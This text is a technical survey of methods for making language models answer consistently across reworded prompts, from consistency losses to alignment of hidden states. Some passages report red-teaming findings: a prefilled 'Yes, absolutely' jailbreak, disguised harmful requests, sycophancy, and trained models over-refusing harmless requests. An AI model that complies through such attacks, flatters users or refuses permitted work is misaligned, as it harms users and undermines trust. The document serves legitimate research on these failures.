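Elazar and colleagues used the two-way KL to train BERT-base on ParaRel, their benchmark of reworded fill-in-the-blank facts. For each fact, they inserted the subject into every pattern of the relation, recorded BERT's probabilities for the missing word, and summed the two-way KL over all pairs of patterns. A relation with nine patterns has 36 pairs, but the model processes only nine sentences for each fact.

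The loss covers only the candidate answers for each relation, such as the names of languages. This leaves most of the vocabulary alone and helps to preserve what the model already knows. The researchers also kept BERT's original training task, which is to predict words hidden in a text:

loss = λ × (sum of the two-way KL over all pairs of patterns) + masked-word loss

The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalises inconsistency. For the masked-word task, sentences made from the ParaRel patterns worked better than Wikipedia text.

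They trained on three relations: the original language of a work, what something is named after, and the network that first broadcast a programme. They used three other relations to choose the settings and the remaining 25 for testing. The experiment tested whether training a model to be consistent about television networks also makes it more consistent about, say, birthplaces.

| Training of BERT-base | Accuracy (%) | Pairwise consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
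|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Both losses, whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| Masked-word loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Rule: always the commonest object | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |

With both losses, consistency rose by 5.8 points and consistent accuracy by 5.9. This was early evidence that consistency learned on a few relations can carry over to others. But the masked-word loss alone raised them by 2.7 and 3.6 points, so the consistency loss added only 3.1 and 2.3. Even with both, more than a third of the answer pairs still disagreed.

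The improvement did not carry over to another task. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned both the consistency-trained model and an ordinary BERT on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and the two models performed about equally well on both the original questions and reworded ones. BERT-base is also very small by current standards, so the experiment matters today mainly for its loss function and the effect of removing half of it.

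### Why the loss can make a model collapse

As the swarm distillation experiments showed, a model can minimise a consistency loss by giving every input the same answer. The loss is also zero if the model always assigns 50% probability to each of Yes and No. Training can therefore lower the loss by teaching the model either to recognise equivalent questions or to ignore the question. Ignoring it is often easier because it requires no understanding of the content.

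This probably explains the results for the consistency loss alone. Consistency reached 80.8%, the highest of any trained version, while accuracy fell to 16.9%. That accuracy is worse than always naming the most common object would achieve, so the model had not even settled on good default answers. Elazar and colleagues describe the failure as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. They do not report how often the model repeated the same answer, so it is unclear how close it came to a full collapse.

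Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a consistency loss alone to train MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. After one pass through the data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the level of chance.

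*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, warns of a less obvious form of collapse, in which models might avoid contradicting themselves by becoming so cautious that they say little of use. It recommends combining consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

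### A combined loss for medical questions

MedGemma's answers can change sharply when a question is reworded. For one X-ray, the model gave Yes a probability above 99.9% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), but only 35% when asked "Is pleural fluid present?"

To reduce such differences without causing collapse, Sadanandan and Behzadan added a term for accuracy. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for Yes and No under the two wordings, and y is the correct answer, then:

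loss = ½ × [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)] + λ × [−log P(y) − log Q(y)]

The researchers set λ to 1. The accuracy term prevents collapse. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% under one wording and 80% under the other has a consistency loss of 0.04. A model that gives Yes a probability of 99% every time has a consistency loss of zero, so training on consistency alone would favour it. With the accuracy term, the first model's total loss is 0.37. The second model's total loss is 0.02 when the correct answer is Yes and 9.21 when it is No, an average of 4.6 if the two are equally common.

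The researchers trained LoRA adapters, about 0.1% of all parameters, in layers 15 to 19 of the language model, using 500 pairs of questions with known answers. They kept the part of the model that processes images fixed. They then tested the model on questions from MIMIC-CXR, the American chest X-ray collection used in training, and from PadChest, a Spanish one. Both test sets had equal numbers of Yes and No answers.

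| Test set | Answers that changed with the wording (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (158 questions), before | 14.6 | 84.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, after | 4.4 | 82.3 |
| PadChest (250 questions), before | 13.6 | 66.4 |
| PadChest, after | 7.8 | 69.4 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the number of questions with conflicting answers fell from 23 to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained model answered Yes 76 times and No 82 times, so it had not collapsed to a single answer. On average, rewording a question changed the odds of Yes by a factor of about 5 before training and 1.4 after it.

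The experiment does not show how much the consistency term contributed. The researchers tested it alone and with the accuracy term, but they did not test the accuracy term alone. That would be ordinary fine-tuning on both wordings, which might have produced much of the same improvement. The paper is also unclear about how the researchers chose the test questions. One passage describes evaluation pairs on which the original model was close to undecided, and using such pairs would exaggerate the gain, but the results section describes an ordinary test split.

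Sadanandan and Behzadan chose to train layers 15 to 19 because they had found a component in layer 17 that responded to phrasing and affected the answer. But training layers 0 to 10, or a random block (layers 5 to 9), steadied the probabilities more. The layers where sensitivity to wording shows up are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train to correct it.

### Consistent answers that ignore the image

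Sadanandan and Behzadan later compared LoRA in layers 15 to 19 with LoRA in all 34 layers. The next table shows their results from *PSF-Med* (2026), a larger benchmark that also includes VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. "Changed" is the share of paraphrases whose answer differed from the answer to the original question.

| Version of MedGemma-4B | MIMIC-CXR: accuracy / changed (%) | PadChest: accuracy / changed (%) | VinDr-CXR: accuracy / changed (%) |
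|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3 / 6.7 | 59.0 / 13.1 | 57.2 / 12.7 |
| LoRA in layers 15–19 | 89.9 / 4.2 | 82.1 / 7.5 | 74.7 / 8.5 |
| LoRA in all layers | 84.3 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 10.3 | 53.5 / 5.8 |

The version with LoRA in five layers was more accurate and more consistent than the original on all three collections. It is unclear why its accuracy on PadChest rose by 23 points here and by only 3 in the balanced test. Training all the layers gave the fewest changed answers on two collections, but accuracy on PadChest fell from 59% to 40%.

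Even a consistent and accurate model may not be using the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this in *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) by removing the image and asking the question again. They called an answer "dangerous" if it was the same for every wording and stayed the same without the image. On 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the share of dangerous answers was 25.5% for the original model, 58.2% with LoRA in five layers and 78.6% with LoRA in all layers.

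Part of that increase is automatic, because only consistent answers can count as dangerous. The share of all answers, consistent or not, that stayed the same without the image rose less, from 55% to 65% and 81%. Even a perfect model would give the same answer with and without the image about half the time, because the test has only two possible answers, which are equally common. The original model's 55% is therefore unremarkable, but 81% suggests that the model with LoRA in all layers often answered from the question alone.

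This failure resembles a partial collapse, in which the model still distinguishes between questions but stops using some of the information that should determine the answer. The paper mentions only the KL term when describing the training, so these models may have lacked the accuracy term that protects against full collapse. An accuracy term might not prevent this failure, though, since a model can often guess correctly from how common a condition is.

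The effect also depends on the model. Training made LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, use the image more but answer less consistently. The share of PadChest questions on which it gave the same answer with and without the image fell from 99% to 65%, but the share of questions on which its answer changed with the wording rose from 1.5% to about 25%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (*Attention Without Grounding*, 2026) also hid small patches of each X-ray, one at a time, to see which parts affected MedGemma's answers. The parts that received the most attention were not the ones that affected the answers most, either before or after the training that made the answers more consistent.

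The researchers suggest a loss that would reward consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without the image. They have not tested it, and it would often fail to reward consistent correct answers, because the correct answer is often the same as the model's guess without the image. Testing the model with the image removed can at least reveal whether it is ignoring the image before anyone relies on it.

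### Prompt perturbation consistency learning

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used a similar combination for voice assistants. Their method, PPCL, has three terms:

loss = λ₁ × (cross-entropy on the original) + λ₂ × (cross-entropy on the altered version) + λ₃ × (JS divergence between the two outputs)

Cross-entropy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which here also guards against collapse.

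A voice assistant has to work out what the user wants (the intent) and pick out the relevant details (the slots). For "wake me up at five am this week", the intent is to set an alarm, and the slots are the time "five am" and the date "this week". Qiang and colleagues altered such requests by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing whole requests, and replacing words with similar-sounding ones to imitate speech recognition errors, such as "give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite". The assistant should respond to the similar-sounding words as it would to the originals, even though their meanings differ.

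The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the original requests, then trained it for two more passes with the full loss. The table shows how far the model's score dropped between original and altered requests on MASSIVE, a set of requests from Amazon, as a percentage of its original score.

| Training | Synonyms: intents | Synonyms: slots | Paraphrases: intents | Paraphrases: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
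| Original requests only | 13.9 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Adding the JS term only | 12.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 15.1 |
| Adding cross-entropy on 5,000–6,000 altered requests | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| PPCL with the same 5,000–6,000 requests | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Adding cross-entropy on about 50,000 altered requests | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Across all three kinds of alteration, PPCL removed 59% of the drop for intents and 69% for slots. Most of this benefit came from ordinary training on altered requests. Cross-entropy on those requests, without the JS term, removed 46% for intents and 49% for slots, and adding the JS term raised these figures by 13 and 20 percentage points. When the JS term was used without correct answers for the altered requests, it removed an average of 9% for intents and 15% for slots.

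More data can partly replace the JS term. Ordinary training on about 50,000 altered requests removed 58% of the drop for intents and 59% for slots. For paraphrases, it matched PPCL on intents and did better on slots. PPCL's main advantage is therefore that it needs about a tenth as many altered examples, which matters less now that language models can write paraphrases cheaply.

The benefit also varied between datasets. The JS term reduced the slot drop for paraphrases from 9.0% to 3.2% on ATIS, a set of requests for flight information, but only from 29.0% to 28.5% on SNIPS, a set of voice commands. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights separately for each dataset, so someone using PPCL on a new task might have to do the same.

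The results give the size of the drop after PPCL but not the scores on the original requests, so a smaller drop could also come from a fall in those scores. They also do not measure agreement on individual requests, so gains on some could cancel out losses on others. In a later comparison, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found that PPCL reduced the divergence between outputs only on tasks and templates like those used in training, if at all.

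A consistency term can also fail to help. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a small classifier called SetFit and trained it on MASSIVE with three altered versions of each request. Consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0%, and accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9%. On a second dataset, where the classifier was little better than chance, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. According to the paper, SetFit's ordinary training already pulls together all requests with the same intent, so the extra term had little to add. The altered versions were also crude, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words, which can change a request's meaning.

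### What is lost with longer answers

Comparing two distributions is straightforward when a model's answer is a single word, but longer answers have a separate distribution for each token. For synonyms and sound-alikes, the two outputs have the same length, so PPCL calculates the JS divergence at each position and takes the average. A paraphrase can change the length of the output, so the positions may not line up. In that case, PPCL averages the distributions within each output and calculates one JS divergence between the two averages.

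This average discards word order. Suppose a model outputs "from Boston to Denver" for a flight request and "from Denver to Boston" for its paraphrase, with probability 1 for each word. The two outputs contain the same words, so their averages are identical and the JS divergence is zero, even though one booking would be wrong. The cross-entropy terms would penalise the error, but the consistency term would not.

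A contradiction also adds less to the loss when the answer is longer, with or without this averaging. The JS divergence between a certain one-word Yes and a certain one-word No is 0.69. If the same contradiction is one token in a 100-token answer and the other 99 tokens match, the divergence is about 0.007. The word that decides the meaning counts no more than any other, so a model could reduce the loss more by matching its style and phrasing across wordings than by correcting the contradiction.

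Comparing outputs token by token has a basis in theory. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token if the earlier tokens come from the model's own samples. But *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which uses a per-token KL penalty, notes that training divides this sum by the length of the answer and may take the earlier tokens from a fixed text. The equality then no longer holds exactly, and the paper leaves open whether a lower penalty makes the final answers agree more.

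Long answers can also mean the same thing in different words, and a per-token loss would penalise this harmless difference. PPCL largely avoids these problems because its outputs are labels in a fixed format.

### What the training requires

All these losses need pairs of wordings that have the same meaning and require the same output. If one template requires "Yes" or "No" and another requires "True" or "False", a model that answers both correctly will give different words, and the loss will penalise it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* therefore applied PPCL only to templates with the same expected response.

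Training with these losses also needs access to the model's probabilities and weights. A commercial fine-tuning service that accepts only example answers cannot run a custom loss, though it can run ordinary training on paraphrases. The losses are also harder to compute for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning, and there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over. Training can compare the answers that follow a few sampled chains, but that gives only an estimate.

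The consistency term is attractive mainly because it needs no correct answers, so it can be used on unlabelled questions. However, both the medical study and PPCL used correct answers for every wording to keep the model from collapsing. Swarm distillation did without them by training few weights and stopping early, but it made the model less accurate on some tasks. When correct answers are available, ordinary fine-tuning on the same paraphrases is also an option. It is simpler and accounted for most of PPCL's improvement.

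## Losses that align internal representations

A loss can compare a model's internal states on two wordings of a prompt instead of comparing its answers. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The answer depends on these states, so the model would answer two paraphrases in the same way if they produced the same hidden states. In practice, hidden states often reflect a prompt's wording more than its meaning, and several groups have tried to change that.

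### How hidden states group prompts

The researchers who built ParaRel examined the hidden states that BERT-large uses to fill in a blank. They took sentences about the capitals of many countries, with several sentence patterns for each country. The states for most sentences lay close to those for other sentences with the same pattern. If the states mainly represented facts, those for the same country would lie close together regardless of pattern. The researchers found the same tendency in other relations using a clustering algorithm.

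However, this grouping did not explain BERT's inconsistency. BERT-large was 92% consistent about capitals even though its hidden states for capitals grouped by pattern. In all but one of the models tested, the strength of the grouping barely correlated with consistency across relations. A hidden state also carries information about grammar and style, so two states can be far apart and still lead to the same answer.

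Newer models show similar grouping. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small models to play two text games, one about finding objects in a grid and one about household tasks. They described each situation in four formats, including a list, a layout with XML-like tags and ordinary prose. After training on one format, two Flan-T5 models completed more than 90% of the household tasks in that format, but success fell notably when the format changed. The researchers call this prompt overfitting. They also found that the models' hidden states were strongly biased towards format, with different situations in the same format looking more alike than the same situation in different formats.

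Some evidence suggests that the distance between hidden states is related to a model's behaviour. Kang and colleagues found that formats whose states were further apart gave conflicting answers more often. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured distances in Llama 2 13B Chat for 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. Answer quality tended to drop more when the worst-performing paraphrase was further from the original, but the correlation was only 0.36. Distance therefore only weakly predicts which paraphrases will lower answer quality, and reducing it may not make the answers agree.

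### Contrastive instruction tuning

The simplest loss pulls the hidden states of paraphrases together. A model could minimize it by giving every input the same state, which is collapse again. Contrastive losses prevent this by also pushing apart the states of inputs that should have different answers.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, apply this idea to the instructions that surround a task. Suppose the original prompt is "Is this sentence grammatical?" followed by a correct sentence. Their method, CoIN, builds two kinds of pairs:

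- **Pulled together:** the original prompt and a paraphrased instruction with the same sentence and the same answer.
- **Pushed apart:** the original prompt and the same instruction with a different sentence whose answer is "No".

The second kind is deliberately hard to separate, because the two prompts share most of their words. Yan and colleagues first tried pushing apart the representations of prompts from unrelated tasks, but the model already separated those well, so it learned little from them.

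CoIN measures closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It uses the hidden state of the last token. If s⁺ is the similarity between the original and its paraphrase, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the original and a prompt with a different answer, then:

contrastive loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺/τ) + sum of exp(s⁻/τ))]

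The constant τ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. With one contrasting prompt, similarities of 0.8 for the paraphrase and 0.7 for the contrast give a loss of 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 2.13. If all the hidden states are identical, the loss is 0.69, so this collapse no longer minimises it. CoIN adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss to preserve the model's ability to write answers, and scales the contrastive loss to a similar size. When the researchers gave the contrastive loss too much weight, accuracy fell sharply.

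They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model based on LLaMA, on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets. They trained a control model on the same data with only the ordinary loss. The table shows average accuracy on ten language-understanding datasets, with instructions that neither model was trained on.

| Change to the instruction | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | CoIN (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
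| None | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Altered characters | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random string added at the end | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Whole instruction paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

Both models learned from the same examples, so the gains come from the contrastive loss. All of the reworded instructions in CoIN's training data were paraphrases, yet CoIN helped least on paraphrased instructions in the test, even less than on unaltered ones. Yan and colleagues found a possible reason when they plotted the hidden states for one dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, prompts grouped by the type of change. CoIN largely merged prompts with altered characters, words and endings into the unaltered group, but the paraphrases stayed relatively far away.

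The gains also varied between tasks. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on judging grammar and 5 on recognising paraphrases, and the spread across instructions fell by about half. The accuracy gains were less than 2 points on sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment did not measure whether the model gave the same answer to each question under different instructions, so some of the improvement could be in accuracy rather than consistency.

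Aissi and colleagues used a related loss for their game-playing models. It penalizes a model unless its internal representations of the same situation in two formats are closer together, by a fixed margin, than its representations of two different situations. The model can then learn from several formats while playing in only one during training. The researchers report better performance in unfamiliar formats and better answers to questions about the game.

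### Latent adversarial paraphrasing

CoIN depends on written paraphrases, which may not include the wordings that cause the most trouble. Latent adversarial paraphrasing, the method that Fu and Barez propose, needs no paraphrases at all. It alters the model's hidden states directly and treats the result as an imaginary rewording. Each training step has two loops:

1. **The inner loop looks for a large shift.** With the model's weights frozen, the program adds a vector δ to the hidden states at one layer. It makes δ as large as possible, as long as the loss on the reference answer changes by no more than a small amount ε.
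2. **The outer loop trains against the shift.** The program freezes δ and updates the model's weights so that the model gives the reference answer despite it.

The inner loop limits how much the loss can change, as a proxy for preserving meaning. A penalty enforces this limit by growing whenever the loss changes by more than ε. Some training examples also go through ordinary fine-tuning without a shift.

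The limit only loosely ensures that a shift preserves meaning, because a shift can leave the reference answer equally likely without corresponding to any sentence a person could write. The limit also works against the method's purpose. The inner loop searches for large shifts because distant paraphrases are assumed to do the most damage, but it rejects any shift that makes the reference answer less likely by more than ε, so a tight limit leaves the outer loop little to correct.

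Fu and Barez tested the method on RobustAlpaca, the same 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probability that each answer was better than GPT-4's answer to the original request. The worst-case win rate is the average of each request's lowest probability.

| Training | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
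| Adding paraphrases to the data | 1.77 | 1.64 | 2.50 |
| Matching outputs across paraphrases | 3.09 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Older adversarial method, with a limit on the size of the shift | 2.04 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99 | 1.59 | 4.01 |

The method improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4 points, as the abstract reports. But two simpler methods did better on Llama 3, and adding paraphrases did slightly better on Mistral. The largest gain comes from a test with only 40 requests, where one more outright win in the worst case adds 2.5 points.

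The results also vary between experiments by about as much as the method improves them. In a separate experiment that tested the method's components, the full method had a worst-case win rate of 4.98% on Llama 3 8B instead of 1.99%. The paper does not explain the difference. Average win rates rose by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and the gap between the best and worst cases widened slightly for Llama 3.

The method did little harm to general ability, and it may help more when combined with other training. After further training on people's preferences between answers, Llama 3's average win rate was 31.5% with the method and 24.6% without it. The worst-case rates were still nearly equal, at 5.1% and 4.8%.

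### Correcting a systematic shift

Random changes to a prompt can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shift is a major cause of errors and that a simple correction can undo much of it.

The shift arises because neural networks are not linear. Suppose a unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. On a clean prompt, its input and output are both 0. Small changes to the prompt raise or lower the input by 1 equally often. The input still averages 0, but the output is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5.

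The correction, which the researchers call debiasing, subtracts an estimate of this shift:

corrected output = original output − b

In the simplest version, b is a constant for each output. A more flexible version estimates b for each prompt from its hidden state, using a linear formula fitted to pairs of clean and altered prompts. Fitting the formula takes a single calculation, requires no correct answers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

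A constant correction works only if the shift has roughly the same direction for different inputs. Suppose a model answers Yes when a score is above zero, and two clean questions score +2 and −2. If typing errors add 3 to both scores, the second rises to +1 and the model gets it wrong, but subtracting 3 restores both. If the errors instead pull the scores to +0.5 and −0.5, no constant can restore both, because moving one score away from zero moves the other towards it. Debiasing also doesn't remove random variation around the average shift. In some tasks the changes improved accuracy, so there was no drop to correct.

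Zhou and colleagues tested the flexible version on classification tasks where altered prompts had lowered accuracy. Format changes altered the prompt's layout, while text changes included typing errors, markup and invisible characters. The first two columns of figures show how much the changes lowered accuracy, relative to clean prompts, and how much of that loss the correction recovered. The last column shows how the correction affected accuracy on clean prompts.

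| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost (%) | Loss recovered (%) | Effect on clean prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The correction lowers accuracy on clean prompts because the model applies it to every prompt, including those with no shift to remove. For Llama 3.1 with text changes, it lowered accuracy on clean prompts by roughly as much as it raised accuracy on altered ones. The correction also fails in some cases that the averages don't show. On one task, format changes lowered OLMo 3's accuracy by 13.4 points, and the correction lowered it by another 1.3 points while also lowering accuracy on clean prompts by 9.6 points. Adding a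 term to the fitting can reduce the drop on clean prompts, but usually makes the recovery on altered prompts smaller.

For longer answers, the researchers corrected hidden states in the middle of the network. Text changes lowered Qwen3's score on GSM8K arithmetic problems by 34.3 points. Correcting layer 8 reversed 69% of that drop, but correcting layer 32 made it 80% larger. Correcting late layers also failed on two sets of trivia questions and a summarisation task.

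None of these changes were paraphrases. A typing error makes a small change to a known prompt, so the clean version provides a baseline for measuring the shift in hidden states. Two good paraphrases are equally valid, so neither is a natural baseline, and it is unclear whether different rewordings of a question would shift the hidden states in the same direction.

### Activation consistency training

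Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, also treats one version of a prompt as clean. It trains the model to process a question as though an added hint or disguise were absent. It works on the residual stream, the running total for each token to which every layer adds its results. If h is the state of the model in training and h₀ the state of a frozen copy from before training, then:

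loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two vectors. Suppose the altered prompt is "A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5" and the clean prompt lacks the first sentence. The loss compares the states only over the longest ending that the two prompts share, which here starts at "What", because training on all positions was unstable. The loss never uses the model's answers.

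Before training, they checked whether matching the states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on altered prompts but replaced its hidden states with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the states in a single layer gave only 65%. Training raised the figure from 49% to 64%, less than half the 37-point gain from direct replacement. One reason may be that replacement covered the whole prompt, while training covered only the ending.

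The main comparison was with bias-augmented consistency training, which trains the model to give the altered prompt the same answer it gives the unaltered one. Each cell of the table gives the result before training, after activation training and after this output-level training. The first column shows how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. The second shows how often it complied with disguised harmful requests in the ClearHarm test, and the third shows how often it answered harmless requests that looked harmful.

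| Model | Avoided the user's error (%) | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Answered harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 / 89.4 |
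| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

The two methods performed about equally on sycophancy for the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the study, activation training had almost no effect on sycophancy, and the model's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. Output-level training did slightly better on both measures.

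Output-level training was much better than activation training at stopping disguised harmful requests, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the table. After activation training, Gemini refused fewer harmless requests but still complied with more than half of the harmful ones. Applying both methods at once gave nearly the same results as output-level training alone, possibly because the output-level updates were much larger.

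Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which here trains the model to prefer the clean answer to the one it gave under the altered prompt. This worked best against sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B, but it made Gemini more sycophantic, reducing how often it avoided the user's error from 86.0% to 73.0%. Training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo did the most damage, cutting its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%.

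The two kinds of consistency training appear to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training made the model less sycophantic but moved its hidden states for clean and altered prompts further apart. Activation training brought those states together without noticeably raising the probability of the clean answers' exact wording. A model can behave more consistently without its internal states becoming more alike, which fits the finding that BERT was consistent about capitals even though it grouped them by pattern.

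### Training other parts of the network

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) developed a loss for each part. One uses cosine similarity to compare the states inside the MLPs. The other uses the JS divergence to compare attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

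On multiple-choice questions with a hint, the internal methods worked far better than output-level training. Averaged over five models, 2% of the hint's original effect remained after attention training, 4% after activation training and 19% after MLP training, compared with 78% after output-level training. The output-level result is surprisingly poor, and the training may have been too light for this method. In one test, output-level training had no effect on Gemma 3 4B, although Irpan and colleagues had gained 12 points with the same model.

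The benefit was also narrow. On a separate set of opinion questions, where 50% agreement would mean no sycophancy, the models agreed with the user 90% of the time before training and 80% to 84% of the time after training with the internal methods. Attention training reduced compliance with harmful requests on average but raised Qwen3 4B's compliance on ClearHarm from 6% to 27%.

Three other tests reveal where matching internal states can fail or do harm.

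A prompt that lists harmless facts about a historical figure can lead a model to answer as that person. MLP training stopped this completely, but for harmless figures such as Marie Curie and Gandhi, it also lowered a judge's rating of how well the model's answers fitted human values from 90 to 60 out of 100. Output-level training raised that rating to 100. All 20 harmless figures scored exactly 60 after MLP training, so the model may have been giving much the same reply each time. Attention training preserved good answers for harmless figures but stopped only about half of the impersonations.

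When a user rejects every answer, Gemma 3 27B begins to write as though distressed. After 20 rejections of its replies to everyday requests, 62% of its responses showed strong signs of distress. This rose to between 85% and 90% after training with the three internal methods and fell to zero after output-level training. Gautam and colleagues attribute the internal methods' failure to the clean prompt, which contains only the original question and so has nothing to match with the long exchange that causes the behaviour.

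An attacker can start the model's reply with "Yes, absolutely" and let the model continue. A language model reads from left to right, so these words can't affect its hidden states for the prompt, and a loss that compares those states with and without the attack is zero from the start. Output-level training eliminated the attack's effect in both models tested. Activation training barely changed the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and more than doubled it in Gemma 3 27B, from 36 to 80 points of extra compliance.

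In a summary of this work, Gautam and colleagues recommend the internal methods when every token of interest has a clean counterpart, and output-level training when the problem develops over a whole response.

### Why paraphrases are harder to align

True paraphrases rarely meet that condition. "When did *The Simpsons* first air?" and "In what year did *The Simpsons* premiere?" share a few words in the middle, but the only ending they share is the question mark and any formatting after it. Activation training as Irpan and colleagues designed it would compare only those final tokens. Neither they nor Gautam and colleagues tested their methods on paraphrases.

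CoIN avoids having to match tokens between paraphrases by comparing only the last token's state. But that state has to summarise the whole prompt, and the model can still use the unaligned states of earlier tokens when it writes its answer. This may be another reason CoIN helped least with paraphrases. Latent adversarial paraphrasing doesn't need matching tokens either, but nothing ensures that its shifts in the model's internal states resemble real rewordings.

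Like the losses that compare outputs, all these methods need access to the model's weights. They also require more settings than output-level training, such as which layers to compare and how to measure distance. Whether a method works can depend on these choices. In one test of MLP training on Gemma 3 4B, using cosine similarity removed 87% of a hint's effect, while using a squared distance between rescaled states removed 33%.

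## Consistency rewards for free-form answers

Suppose a user asks in two different ways whether to repay a loan or invest first, and a model gives these replies:

- "Pay off the loan before you invest."
- "Clear your debts first and buy shares later."

The replies give the same advice but have no words in common, so a token-by-token loss would penalise them. The alternative is to let the model write both answers in full, score how well they agree, and train on the score.

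The score depends on sampled text, so it provides no gradient for ordinary training. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's behaviour and its explanations of that behaviour to match, faces the same problem and solves it with reinforcement learning. The model samples answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler option is preference training, which sorts answers into better and worse and trains the model to favour the better ones.

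### Preference training on self-graded answers

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, used preference training as the second of two stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on reworded instructions.** This is ordinary paraphrase training, applied to each task's instruction and not to its inputs.
2. **Preference training.** The fine-tuned model answers each input under ten instructions and grades its own answers. An answer of the wrong type gets 0, an incorrect answer of the right type gets 1, and a correct answer gets 2. Training then makes answers graded 2 more likely than those with lower grades.

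For each pair, the ranking loss is max(0, log P(worse) − log P(better)), which is zero once the better answer is more likely. The researchers add the ordinary loss on the highest-graded answer.

The second stage is called consistency alignment training, but the model grades each of its answers separately instead of comparing them with one another. The model is given the dataset's correct answer when grading, so the method needs labels but not human preference ratings. For free-form tasks, the grading prompt also accepts any fluent, plausible answer. Two plausible answers that contradict each other could therefore both get a score of 2, and the ranking loss would not penalize the contradiction.

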